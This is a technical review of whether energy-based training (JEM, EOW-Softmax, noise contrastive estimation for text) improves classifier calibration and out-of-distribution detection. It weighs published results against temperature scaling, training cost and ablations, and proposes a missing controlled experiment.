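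Accuracy fell by between 0.7 and 1.7 points with temperature scaling on these three datasets. Dividing the logits can't cause this, since it doesn't change which class scores highest. Accuracy fell because the held-out images were taken from the training set, which left the network fewer to learn from. Even so, temperature scaling had a lower NLL than the JEM on every dataset except Tiny-ImageNet.

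EOW-Softmax did better than both, but only slightly better than DBLE. With 15 bins and 10,000 test images, a perfectly calibrated classifier of this accuracy could have an ECE of up to about 1.4 points from noise alone, so neither 1.08 nor 1.10 on CIFAR-100 is clearly different from zero. The NLL is more informative. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.20 lower for EOW-Softmax than for temperature scaling, and the calibration error left after temperature scaling is too small to explain that gap. Most of the gap is probably due to better refinement, meaning that EOW-Softmax separated the classes better or that its confidence better distinguished correct predictions from wrong ones.

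### Where the baseline figures came from

Wang and colleagues probably copied most of the baseline results in this comparison from Xing and colleagues. For seven methods, including ordinary training, label smoothing, mixup, temperature scaling and DBLE, all 12 figures per method match digit for digit, which would not happen with new runs averaged over five seeds. Wang and colleagues seem to have trained only EOW-Softmax, JEM and one other method themselves.

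The two teams trained their networks differently, which weakens the comparison. Xing and colleagues started with a learning rate of 0.1, and Wang and colleagues with 0.0001. There appears to be no softmax network trained with Wang and colleagues' settings, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the energy term rather than the settings.

The copied rows also leave out the ensemble of four networks, which had higher accuracy than EOW-Softmax on every dataset and a clearly lower NLL on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

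Wang and colleagues do not report the spread across their five seeds, but another experiment in their paper gives some idea of how much the results vary. When they applied the sampler at different places in the network, again on CIFAR-100, EOW-Softmax had an ECE between 1.73 and 2.17 points and an accuracy between 73.1 and 73.9 percent. The ECE was roughly double that in the main experiment, so something about the set-up must have differed. An ECE this high would put EOW-Softmax well behind DBLE and not far ahead of temperature scaling.

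### Noise contrastive estimation for text

Langevin sampling changes an input by small amounts, which works for pixels but not for words. *Joint Energy-based Model Training for Better Calibrated Natural Language Understanding Models* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) therefore used noise contrastive estimation (NCE), which learns a density by telling real data from artificial data.

1. For each real text, draw K noise texts from a distribution p_N whose probabilities are known.
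2. Use the model's density p(x) to predict whether each text is real. By Bayes' rule, the probability is p(x) / (p(x) + K × p_N(x)).
3. Train the model with cross-entropy on these predictions.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the predictions are best when p(x) equals the true density. This also determines the scale of p(x), because if it were double the true density everywhere, too many texts would be classified as real. NCE therefore doesn't require computing the normalising constant or running a sampler during training.

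He and colleagues wrote the density as p(x) = exp(−E(x)) × p_N(x), so that the tiny probabilities of whole texts cancel. The probability that a text is real becomes

1 / (1 + K × exp(E(x)))

K is usually 8, meaning there are eight noise texts for each real one. A text with an energy of 0 then has a probability of 0.11 of being real, which is the base rate of one in nine, and a text with an energy of −5 has a probability of 0.95. The energy only has to measure how much more common a text is among real texts than among noise texts.

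The noise has to resemble real text. The team first generated noise with GPT-2, a language model, after fine-tuning it on the training texts, but the classifier distinguished this noise from real text so easily that it learned little. They then hid 40 percent of the words in real texts and had GPT-2 fill them in. In one film review, "ridiculous" became "hilarious".

He and colleagues added the NCE loss to cross-entropy while fine-tuning RoBERTa, a pretrained text encoder, and compared three energy functions.

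- The "scalar" energy comes from a separate output, which the classifier doesn't use.
- The "hidden" energy is the one JEM uses, which combines all the logits.
- The "sharp-hidden" energy is minus the largest logit.

For logits of 2 and 0, the hidden energy is −2.13 and the sharp-hidden energy is −2. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (Ou, 2022) describes training as harder on discrete data such as text than on continuous data, because the number of possible sequences becomes extremely large.

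### Results on text

He et al. compared energy-based training with three other methods on tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. Posterior-calibrated training adds a calibration penalty to the loss. Temperature scaling and scaling-binning correct the outputs of a trained network. Scaling-binning does this by fitting a smooth correction and then sorting the corrected outputs into bins. The team fitted these last two methods once on the training set and once on half of the development set, a separate set of labelled examples. They used the other half for testing.

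The table gives class-wise ECE in points with 20 bins. "Energy" is the hidden version, which had the lowest average of the three.

| Task | Ordinary | Posterior-calibrated | Temperature, training set | Energy | Temperature, development set | Scaling-binning, development set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| MNLI (inference) | 6.7 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
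| MNLI, other text sources | 6.8 | 6.7 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| QNLI (question answering) | 4.3 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 13.3 | 12.9 | 12.6 | 9.9 | 12.6 | 6.2 |
| CoLA (grammar) | 18.2 | 18.4 | 17.5 | 13.1 | 10.9 | 4.8 |
| RTE (inference, small) | 27.9 | 20.6 | 27.5 | 14.8 | 23.5 | 4.2 |
| WNLI (pronouns) | 5.8 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 18.9 |
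| Average | 10.2 | 9.2 | 9.6 | 6.3 | 7.2 | 5.2 |

The scalar and sharp-hidden versions averaged 7.3 and 6.9 points. Accuracy changed little on most tasks. The hidden version's accuracy fell by 0.7 points on MNLI and rose from 72.4 to 79.7 percent on RTE, though the RTE gain amounts to only about ten questions.

Energy-based training had an average calibration error of 6.3 points, compared with 7.2 for temperature scaling, even when temperature scaling used the development set. The whole advantage comes from RTE, and without that task temperature scaling would be slightly ahead, at 5.2 points to 5.3. In the first five rows of the table, which have the most training data, temperature scaling averaged 2.6 points, compared with 3.1 for the hidden energy function and 2.9 for the sharp-hidden one.

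The temperature-scaling result on RTE is also suspicious. The ordinary network was wrong on 27.6 percent of the test questions, with confidence near 100 percent on every answer. A temperature that minimised the NLL should have brought mean confidence close to accuracy. The calibration error could then still be 23.5 points only if accuracy differed enormously between the two predicted classes. Scaling-binning reduced the error to 4.2 points with the same examples, so a poorly fitted temperature seems more likely. MRPC shows the same pattern.

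The results on the smallest tasks deserve little weight. Half of the WNLI development set is about 35 examples, too few to estimate a calibration error with 20 bins. Scaling-binning's 18.9 points on WNLI are probably also due to the small sample, since the method had to fit its correction to about 35 examples.

### Fair use of held-out data

He et al. fitted the corrections on the training set "for fair comparison", because energy-based training doesn't use the development set. This gives every method the same data but defeats the purpose of the corrections. A fine-tuned network gets most of its training examples right, so its high confidence looks justified there and the best temperature is close to 1. In the table, temperature scaling fitted this way lowers the average ECE by only 0.6 points. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026), a study of a new training loss, omitted temperature scaling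 because its datasets were too small to hold out any examples and fitting on the training set would have undermined the comparison.

Taking the held-out examples from the training set, as Xing and colleagues did, is fairer because it accounts for the data temperature scaling uses, but the held-out set should be no larger than necessary. Xing and colleagues describe theirs as small and don't give its size. On handwritten digits, the error rate rose from 1.7 to 4.9 percent, much more than one would expect from removing a small share of 60,000 images. Temperature scaling fits only one number, which takes a few hundred to a few thousand examples. MNLI has about 393,000 training examples, so holding out 2,000 would remove about 0.5 percent of them. RTE has only about 2,500, so an energy-based method that needs no held-out set would have a real advantage there.

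Grathwohl and colleagues present it as a benefit that JEM, unlike Platt scaling, needs no additional data. That is true of the training itself, but someone still has to choose the settings. Wang and colleagues report ECEs between 1.08 and 2.31 points on CIFAR-100 for three values of λ, and they use the best value in their main comparison. He and colleagues found that one noise text per real text sometimes worked slightly better than eight. Neither group says which data they used to make these choices. If they used the test data, the energy-based methods benefited from data that temperature scaling did not use.

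### Cost per point of improvement

In *Non-Generative Energy Based Models*, Piland, Sweet and colleagues (2023) trained five networks with each of three methods on the same type of GPU, using the official JEM code. An ordinary network took 7.5 hours and a JEM took 85. Their own method, NG-EBM, took 15 hours because it replaces the sampler with a penalty on steep changes in energy around the training images.

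On CIFAR-100, ECE averaged 22.7 points (standard error 0.4) for ordinary training, 8.1 (3.2) for JEM and 3.3 (1.7) for NG-EBM. Each average covers five networks, so JEM's standard error implies a standard deviation of about 7 points across individual networks. A single JEM could therefore easily be much better or worse calibrated than the average.

The slowdown from EOW-Softmax is harder to estimate because its paper doesn't report the time for an ordinary update. An update took 25.2 seconds with sampling in pixel space and 2.4 seconds with sampling at the deepest of the three feature stages tried. If both used 100 sampling steps, an ordinary update would take about 0.37 seconds, based on the same way of counting network passes as for JEM. An update with sampling at the deepest stage would then take about 6.5 times as long as an ordinary one.

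The next table compares the methods on CIFAR-100. The last column shows the extra training time, measured in ordinary training runs, divided by the reduction in ECE.

| Method | Training time compared with ordinary training | Fall in ECE (points) | Extra runs per 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 16.6 | about 0 |
| Label smoothing | 1 | 15.8 | about 0 |
| DBLE | 1.7 | 18.0 | 0.4 |
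| NG-EBM | 2 | 19.4 | 0.5 |
| Ensemble of four | 4 | 17.8 | 1.7 |
| EOW-Softmax | about 6.5 | 18.0 | about 3 |
| JEM | 11.3 | 14.6 | 7 |

The JEM and NG-EBM rows use a worse baseline, 22.7 points instead of 19.1, which makes a large reduction easier to achieve. The JEM row is also too favourable because only about half of the JEM runs finished, and the 85 hours don't include the failed runs.

Averages like these also obscure how much of the improvement comes from temperature scaling, which removes the first 16.6 points of calibration error with almost no extra compute. Reducing the error further, from temperature scaling's 2.5 points to EOW-Softmax's 1.08, takes the equivalent of five or six more training runs. An ensemble takes less compute than that and also improves accuracy.

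On text, when K is 8, the encoder reads nine texts for every labelled example, so fine-tuning takes very roughly nine times as much computation, plus the computation needed to generate the noise. He et al. fine-tuned the ordinary network for longer to see whether it would benefit too, but its accuracy hardly changed and its calibration got worse.

### The missing experiment

The most direct test would be to fit a temperature to both a JEM and an ordinary softmax network with the same architecture, then compare their calibration. No published study seems to have done this. Grathwohl and colleagues and Yang and colleagues compared their models with uncorrected softmax classifiers, and Piland and colleagues didn't include temperature scaling in their calibration comparison either. In *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data*, d'Hondt, Kwolek and colleagues (November 2026) still cited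 earlier JEM papers for the calibration benefit and noted that almost all work on JEMs had used images.

Papers on other training methods routinely make such comparisons. *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (2026) applies five corrections to each training method it tests, to see whether the method's gains persist. *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025) reports ECE before and after temperature scaling, and on CIFAR-10 the scaling reversed the order of two methods. One had the highest uncorrected ECE, 3.86 points, which fell to 0.83 after scaling, while the other had 1.16 points both before and after. Minderer and colleagues point out that temperature scaling removes differences in overall confidence, which can hide other differences between models.

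To run the experiment on JEM, researchers could train at least five JEMs and five softmax networks on CIFAR-100, with the same batch normalization, weight decay and tuning effort, and fit a temperature to each on held-out images. They would then report each temperature, as well as accuracy, NLL and ECE on the test images before and after scaling.

The fitted temperature shows how much a network's logits need rescaling after training. *LiST* (2026) calls a network intrinsically calibrated if its best temperature is 1. If the softmax networks needed a temperature near 2 and the JEMs one near 1, energy-based training would have left little need for temperature scaling.

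Training five JEMs at the speeds Piland and colleagues measured would take about 425 hours on one GPU, plus the time spent on failed runs. Anyone who already has the weights of a JEM and its baseline could skip training and, within minutes, fit the temperatures on half of the test images and evaluate on the other half.

The methods should be compared on NLL, because temperature scaling can bring a softmax network's ECE on CIFAR-100 close to the noise floor, which leaves almost no room for a difference between methods. Scaling can even raise the ECE of a network that was already well calibrated. *On-manifold Adversarial Data Augmentation Improves Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) reports a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 whose calibration error rose when it was scaled with the temperature that gave the best NLL, 0.952. A similarly small rise in ECE after scaling the JEMs would not count against energy-based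 training.

If the temperature-scaled networks matched JEM on NLL and accuracy, JEM's density term would offer no calibration benefit beyond that of fitting a single temperature. JEM would then be worth considering for calibration only where labelled examples are too scarce to hold any out for fitting the temperature. *Impact of Regularization on Calibration and Robustness* (2024) provides a precedent, finding that training with softened labels shrinks a network's internal features and that the effect resembles temperature scaling.

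A lower NLL for the scaled JEMs would be a much stronger result than any published so far. It would mean that the density term had improved either the ranking of predictions by confidence or the probabilities of the other classes, and temperature scaling can do little to improve either. The JEMs would still have to beat an ensemble of about eleven softmax networks, which takes the same time to train.

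The scaled softmax networks could also perform better, because the original JEM was 2 points less accurate than its baseline and temperature scaling can't restore lost accuracy. In the results of Wang and colleagues, temperature scaling had the lower NLL on three of four datasets despite training on fewer images. But those figures probably come from two teams with different settings, so they are only weak evidence.

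## Why energy-based training might improve calibration, and what the ablations show

On CIFAR-100, the original joint energy-based model (JEM) was far less overconfident than a softmax network with the same architecture, but Grathwohl and colleagues did not test why. Researchers have proposed several explanations.

- Both terms of the objective train the same weights, so learning what images look like may keep the network from overfitting the labels. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, argue that purely discriminative training captures the most likely label but not how ambiguous an image is, and that a density term makes the network more sensitive to the structure of its inputs.
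- Training lowers the logits of sampled images, which may stop the network from being confident everywhere. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) describes a more direct method, which searches outside the training data for inputs where the network is most confident and trains it to be uncertain there.
- JEM training resembles adversarial training. Both methods, as Grathwohl and colleagues note, follow a gradient to an image that strongly activates some part of the network, then change the weights to weaken the effect.
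- Wang and colleagues, who proposed EOW-Softmax, blame the softmax for having no way to express that an input is unfamiliar.

The argument about the softmax supports adding an output for uncertainty, as EOW-Softmax does, but it can't explain JEM's results because JEM keeps the ordinary softmax.

### Why a density term need not change confidence

The density term, log p(x), contains no labels. Since the common offset of an image's logits affects only its density, a flexible enough network could fit any density and any class probabilities together:

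z_k(x) = log p(k | x) + log p(x) + constant

In such a network, fitting the density better would affect only the second part, which is the same for every class, so confidence and calibration would not change.

Unlimited data would not give JEM an advantage either. If the network can represent the true probabilities, cross-entropy training recovers them, because cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule. The JEM objective recovers the true joint distribution of images and labels, which implies the same class probabilities, so both classifiers would be perfectly calibrated. Any advantage must therefore come from training on finite data with a network that can't adjust its offset and margins independently, because the same weights produce both.

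A small example shows how shared weights can limit confidence. Suppose inputs are numbers between −2 and 2, with all class A training examples at 1 and all class B examples at −1. The classifier has one weight w and gives logits wx for A and −wx for B, so the margin on every training example is 2w. With cross-entropy alone, the loss keeps falling as w grows, and confidence approaches 1. But a large w also gives the highest density to inputs near −2 and 2, where there are no data, and the JEM objective penalizes this. The best value under that objective is w = 0.90, where confidence is 0.86. If the network could also learn a separate offset for each input, it could lower the density at the ends without changing w, and w would again grow without limit.

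The confidence of 0.86 does not depend on how often the classifier is right. If inputs could range from −3 to 3, the same training examples would give a best w of 0.36 and a confidence of 0.67. Shared weights can thus lower confidence, but the objective does not adjust it to match accuracy. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) points out that growing confidence raises calibration error where a classifier is overconfident but can reduce it where the classifier is underconfident. A density term that lowers confidence would therefore improve calibration in an overconfident network and worsen it in an underconfident one.

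### Why the restraint comes from the samples

On a real image, the density term pushes each logit up by the probability of its class. Together with the classification term, it always gives a total push of +1 on the true class's logit and 0 on the others. Under cross-entropy alone, the push on the true logit shrinks as the network becomes more confident, and is only 0.01 at a confidence of 0.99. A JEM trained only on real images would therefore become overconfident faster than an ordinary classifier.

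Sampled images limit how far the density term raises the logits. Each sample pushes every logit down in proportion to the predicted probability of its class, so most of the push falls on the class with the highest predicted probability. If the samples had the same distribution as the training images, this downward push would on average cancel the density term's upward push from the training images, leaving the ordinary cross-entropy gradient. The density term therefore affects training only to the extent that the two distributions differ.

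The samples also have to share features with real images to affect confidence on a normal test set. The noise penalty of Hein and colleagues removed confidence on noise but left it almost unchanged on CIFAR-10 test images, so lowering a network's confidence far from the data doesn't necessarily lower it near the data.

### Training with and without sampled images

The most direct test of the samples comes from Sustek and colleagues, who changed the JEM objective so that training would not diverge when the samples were poor. They kept the classification term but replaced log p(x) with log p(x | y), the log-probability of an image given its class, which they approximated within each training batch. For a picture of a cat, the approximation is

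exp(its "cat" logit) / sum of exp("cat" logit) over every image in the batch

This is a softmax across images instead of classes. The sum includes the image itself, so the ratio can't exceed 1. A sampled image with a very low "cat" logit adds almost nothing to the sum. The method works even without sampled images, because the other training images remain in the sum.

By Bayes' rule, log p(x | y) equals log p(y | x) + log p(x) − log p(y). The new objective therefore gives the classification term, log p(y | x), twice the weight of the density term, log p(x). Sustek and colleagues derived the objective by adding the mutual information between images and labels to the JEM objective and approximating that information on the training data.

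By default, each batch had 64 training images and 8 images sampled with 20 Langevin steps. The next table gives accuracy in percent and expected calibration error (ECE) in percentage points.

| Training data | Softmax: accuracy / ECE | With samples: accuracy / ECE | Without samples: accuracy / ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.5 / 5.4 | 93.9 / 4.6 | 94.2 / 4.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.0 / 22.6 | 75.7 / 11.6 | 76.7 / 7.6 |
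| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | 77.4 / 18.3 | 79.4 / 14.3 | 81.1 / 13.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 4,000 labels | 33.9 / 51.4 | 35.4 / 19.2 | 38.3 / 23.0 |

On fully labeled CIFAR-100, the new objective lowered ECE by 11 points with Langevin samples and by 15 points without them. Higher accuracy explains only a small part of this improvement. The softmax network's ECE was 81 percent of its error rate. If the network trained without samples had the same ratio, its ECE would be about 19 points instead of 7.6.

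Sustek and colleagues also varied the sampling on CIFAR-100. In most of these runs, the number of Langevin steps rose gradually during training.

| Sampled images per batch | Langevin steps | Accuracy | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20, rising to 40 | 76.0% | 10.9 |
| 8 | 20, rising to 40 | 75.6% | 13.3 |
| 32 | 20, rising to 40 | 74.3% | 14.4 |
| 8 | 20 throughout | 75.7% | 11.6 |
| 8 | 20, rising to 220 | 76.5% | 13.5 |

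Sampling more images per batch made the images look better but worsened calibration. Running up to 220 steps instead of 40 raised accuracy by 0.9 points without improving ECE. Training the network to classify its own generated images correctly, which rewards confident predictions on them, raised ECE from 11.6 to 13.6 points.

These trends are the opposite of what we would expect if good calibration came from a more faithful density, which suggests that most of the gain came from the rest of the objective. Some of it may come from the comparison across the batch. When two pictures of cats appear in the same batch, the new term pushes down the "cat" logit of whichever has more than half of their class's total, which would limit the logits of the easiest images. In a batch of 64 images from 100 classes, a little under half of the images share their class with another one. Sustek and colleagues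 didn't test this explanation. Piland and colleagues' results with NG-EBM also suggest that a more faithful density isn't the main source of good calibration. Their method replaced the sampler with a penalty on steep changes in energy and was better calibrated on average than JEM.

The comparison shows only what samples add to the new objective, which already contains a restraint, so it doesn't show that they are useless in the original JEM. In the original objective, only the samples oppose the constant push on the true logit, so nobody could run the same ablation there. Sustek and colleagues also failed to train an original JEM and quoted its published results instead. Its published ECE on CIFAR-100, 4.9 points, is lower than any of theirs.

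They report one figure per setting, without error bars or the number of runs. The five JEMs that Piland and colleagues trained had a standard deviation of about 7 points in ECE. If the new method varies even half as much, the difference between 11.6 and 7.6 points could be due to chance. The steady rise from 2 to 32 samples is more suggestive, but it comes from only three settings. None of the comparisons includes temperature scaling, which fits a single number and might remove the gain over the softmax network.

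The result for CIFAR-100 with 4,000 labels also goes against the general trend. With 40 labelled images per class, the network with samples had an ECE 3.8 points lower than the one without, though it was less accurate. This fits the argument that a density term can help only when data are limited. But on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, adding the remaining images without labels raised the ECE of the version without samples from 13.8 to 15.5 points, while accuracy rose from 81.1 to 82.5 percent. This is probably because the objective rewards confident predictions on unlabelled images, whether or not the predictions are correct.

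### Whether adversarial training improves calibration

If JEM's calibration came from its resemblance to adversarial training, adversarial training should improve calibration too. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) is the largest comparison in favour of adversarial training. It compares 71 adversarially trained networks, each with a conventionally trained network of the same architecture. The adversarially trained networks were consistently less overconfident, which the paper defines as having lower average confidence on wrong predictions, but they were not always better calibrated on unaltered images.

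Adversarial training lowered confidence on unaltered CIFAR images, but confidence separated correct predictions from wrong ones only about as well as it did in conventional networks. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because some of the adversarially trained networks had used extra data and their conventional counterparts had not. The paper's average ECEs on CIFAR-10, 0.67 for conventional networks and 0.19 for adversarially trained ones, are hard to interpret, because an overconfident network with an error rate of around 5 percent can't have an ordinary ECE of 67 points.

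Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a slight effect in the opposite direction. Across 11 pairs of ImageNet classifiers, adversarial training raised average calibration error from 0.0056 to 0.0068 and lowered accuracy from 82 to 74 percent. (Their calibration measure is a geometric mean of two kinds of error, so these values aren't comparable with ordinary ECEs.) The evidence for the increase is weak, but the results don't support the idea that adversarial training generally helps calibration. Across all 326 models, resistance to attacks didn't correlate significantly with calibration. Hesse and colleagues suggest that earlier studies sometimes contradict each other because they used fewer and older models.

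Underconfidence could explain some of the disagreement. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) examined 23 adversarially trained classifiers and described such models as having an "under-confident nature". Lowering a model's confidence reduces ECE only until confidence matches accuracy.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, compared individual images instead of whole networks, sorting test images into ten groups by how large a change it took to fool the classifier. The easily fooled images generally had the most overconfident predictions, although on ImageNet the most easily fooled group was relatively well calibrated. This makes sense, because a small change can fool the network only when an image lies close to the boundary between two classes, where confidence should be low.

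They used this finding to improve label smoothing. Their method sorts the training images into groups by vulnerability, then smooths each group's labels according to the gap between confidence and accuracy in the matching group of held-out images. The next table shows the ECE, in points, of this method and others on the same Wide ResNet architecture.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
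| Ordinary training | 2.49 | 6.11 |
| Adversarial training with softened labels | 2.37 | 7.95 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.80 | 4.26 |
| Label smoothing | 1.07 | 2.76 |
| Label smoothing by vulnerability | 0.64 | 2.27 |

Training on attacked images had little effect on calibration on CIFAR-10 and worsened it on CIFAR-100, even though the method softens the labels of those images. It worked better to use attacks only to find where the network should be less confident, and to smooth each label accordingly.

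*Too Sharp, Too Sure* (Morosini, Gjika and colleagues, 2026) gives more support to a link between adversarial training and calibration. It defines an image's robust margin as the smallest margin of its true class over the other classes when an attacker may change the image slightly. It proves that ECE is at most K − 1 times the average of exp(−robust margin), where K is the number of classes. The bound is too loose to explain much by itself, because every misclassified image has a negative margin and so adds more than 1 to the sum being averaged. With ten classes and an error rate of 10 percent, the bound is at least 90 points.

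Their experiments are more informative. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with four optimizers (rules for updating the weights). An added robustness term encourages similar predictions on original and attacked images. A separate smoothness term penalizes steep changes in the margin as the pixels change, and can be computed without attacking the images. The table gives ECE in points.

| Optimizer | Cross-entropy | With robustness term | With smoothness term | With both |
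|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 8.1 | 6.2 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| AdamW | 6.1 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Muon | 6.5 | 5.2 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The smoothness term lowered average ECE with all four optimizers, and the robustness term lowered it with three. NG-EBM also penalizes steepness, so some of the gains attributed to energy-based training may be better explained by smoothness than by density. But the networks were small, with accuracies of 75 to 86 percent, and the added terms usually raised accuracy too. Morosini and colleagues also did not compare the results with temperature scaling.

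JEM is also less like adversarial training than descriptions of the two algorithms suggest. Adversarial training trains the network to raise the probability of an attacked image's correct class, whereas JEM training lowers the density of sampled images, which have no labels. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Classifier Can Do More*, measured how much an attack changed the energy of CIFAR-10 images. The average difference was 10.2 for an ordinary classifier, 5.9 for a JEM, and 1.5 and 1.0 for two forms of adversarial training. Under attack, the JEM classified 7 percent of images correctly and the adversarially trained networks about 55 percent. Jiang and colleagues did not measure calibration, but the JEM was so much less robust than the adversarially trained networks that its calibration probably has a different cause.

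### Changing the balance between the two terms

Chang Ortega and colleagues varied the balance between the classification and density terms more systematically than earlier work had. On each dataset, they trained 11 JEMs with the same architecture, giving the density term a weight between 0 and 1 and the classification term the remainder. They rescaled the density term's gradient to match the size of the classification gradient, because otherwise one could far outweigh the other.

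The CIFAR-10 ablation compared each network's probabilities with the labels that many people had given to the same images. If 70 percent of people see a cat and 30 percent a dog, the best output is 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog. The match, measured by cross-entropy, was closest when the density term had a weight of 0.8, which makes its gradient four times as large as that of the classification term. Purely discriminative training gave too little probability to the less popular labels, and purely generative training separated the classes poorly.

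This supports the idea that a density term can improve class probabilities through shared weights, but it isn't a calibration result. Human disagreement about a picture differs from the network's chance of being wrong, and the paper's main results don't include ECE. An overconfident network would also match the human labels better if it became less confident, and temperature scaling can do that without a density term.

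Chang Ortega and colleagues suggest that people disagree most about unusual images, and that the network learns from the density term which images are unusual. They describe this interpretation as post hoc and untested. Fitting a temperature to each of the 11 networks would begin to test it and would take little compute. If a weight of 0.8 still gave the best match, lower confidence alone couldn't explain how the density term improved the probabilities.

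## Energy-based confidence on unfamiliar inputs

A classifier with a low expected calibration error (ECE) on familiar test images may still be confident about images that belong to none of its classes. Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated on 1,000 familiar images, with an ECE of zero and a mean confidence of 0.9, so it gets 900 of them right. Suppose it also has a mean confidence of 0.9 on 1,000 images of unknown objects. All of those predictions are wrong, so its accuracy over the 2,000 images is 45 percent, which is 45 points below its mean confidence.

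### Confidence, energy and AUROC

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) can measure how well a score separates correct predictions from wrong ones, or familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. In the second case, it is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. If three familiar images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two unfamiliar ones score 0.7 and 0.5, the familiar image scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. An AUROC below 0.5 means that unfamiliar inputs tend to score higher than familiar ones.

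One method can have a better AUROC than another but a worse ECE. *VOLTA* (2026) tested how well networks trained on CIFAR-10 could tell its images from those of CIFAR-100. A method that averages predictions over random dropout had a higher AUROC than the paper's own method (0.84 compared with 0.80) but was considerably worse calibrated.

A classifier's logits provide two possible scores, the confidence and the negative energy. The negative energy is the log of the summed exponentials of the logits. In a joint energy-based model (JEM), it equals the log density of the input, up to a constant.

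Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, show how the two scores are related:

log(confidence) = largest logit + energy

Familiar images tend to have a higher largest logit but a lower energy. The log of the confidence is the sum of the two, so these differences partly offset each other and confidence loses some of the information. In one example, a CIFAR-10 image and a house number had similar confidences, 1.0 and 0.99, but their negative energies were 11.2 and 7.1.

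"Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" compared confidence and energy scores from an ordinary Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, using six sets of unfamiliar images. With thresholds set to accept 95 percent of CIFAR-10 images, confidence also accepted 51 percent of the unfamiliar images on average, and energy accepted 33 percent. Using energy raised the average AUROC only from 0.909 to 0.919, and lowered it on house numbers and textures. AUROC covers every possible threshold, so the share of unfamiliar images accepted at a realistic threshold is more informative.

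Fine-tuning on a large collection of outside photographs helped far more. Liu and colleagues penalized the network when a familiar image's energy was too high or an outside image's was too low. This cut the share of unfamiliar images let through to 3 percent. An earlier method that fine-tunes the softmax output with outside photographs reached 9 percent, so most of the improvement came from the photographs.

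Energy's advantage also depends on the network. For one vision transformer, *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports an average AUROC of 0.94 with energy and 0.89 with confidence. On DeiT, another vision transformer, energy averaged 0.72.

### The original JEM tests

Grathwohl and colleagues trained a JEM and an ordinary Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and measured AUROC on six kinds of unfamiliar image.

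| Unfamiliar images | Wide ResNet, confidence | JEM, confidence | JEM, density | JEM, gradient score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Celebrity faces (CelebA) | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Interpolated CIFAR-10 images | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Uniform noise | 0.97 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Constant images | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.75 |

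JEM's confidence was better than the ordinary network's on faces and slightly better on CIFAR-100, but worse on the other four. Its density score separated noise from CIFAR-10 images perfectly, but its confidence was usually higher on the noise than on the images. The two scores can differ this much because adding the same constant to every logit changes the density but not the confidence. Some of JEM's sampling chains start from uniform noise, so training probably gives such noise an especially high energy.

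A density model can easily separate noise from real images. Glow, an older generative model, also had an AUROC of 1.00 on noise, but only 0.05 on house numbers, because it almost always gave them a higher density than the CIFAR-10 images it was trained to model.

High density doesn't guarantee that an input is typical. If a coin lands heads 90 percent of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but it occurs only about three times in 100,000. Grathwohl and colleagues reasoned that the density should change steeply around such untypical points, so their gradient score is minus the size of the log density's gradient with respect to the pixels. It beat JEM's density score on every set except noise, where both were perfect, but on house numbers it still did worse than the ordinary network's confidence.

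Another test started from noise and changed the pixels until the classifier gave "car" a probability above 0.9. The ordinary network reached that level while the image still looked like noise. With an adversarially trained network, the images were somewhat structured but unrealistic, and with JEM they had visible car features.

This seems to conflict with JEM's AUROC of 0.41 on noise. JEM gives most CIFAR-10 images high confidence, so it must have done the same for much of the noise. But the car images in the second test show only that JEM doesn't easily mistake noise for a car. It could still be confident that noise belongs to another class, plausibly "frog", since samples from chains that had recently started from noise almost always looked like frogs.

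### Uneven density scores in JEM++

In JEM++, the faster and more stable version of JEM, the density score changed greatly with the number of full gradient computations per sample. Yang and Ji report these AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10.

| Score | Gradient computations | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 5 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Density | 10 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
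| Density | 20 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Confidence | 5 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Confidence | 10 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Confidence | 20 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

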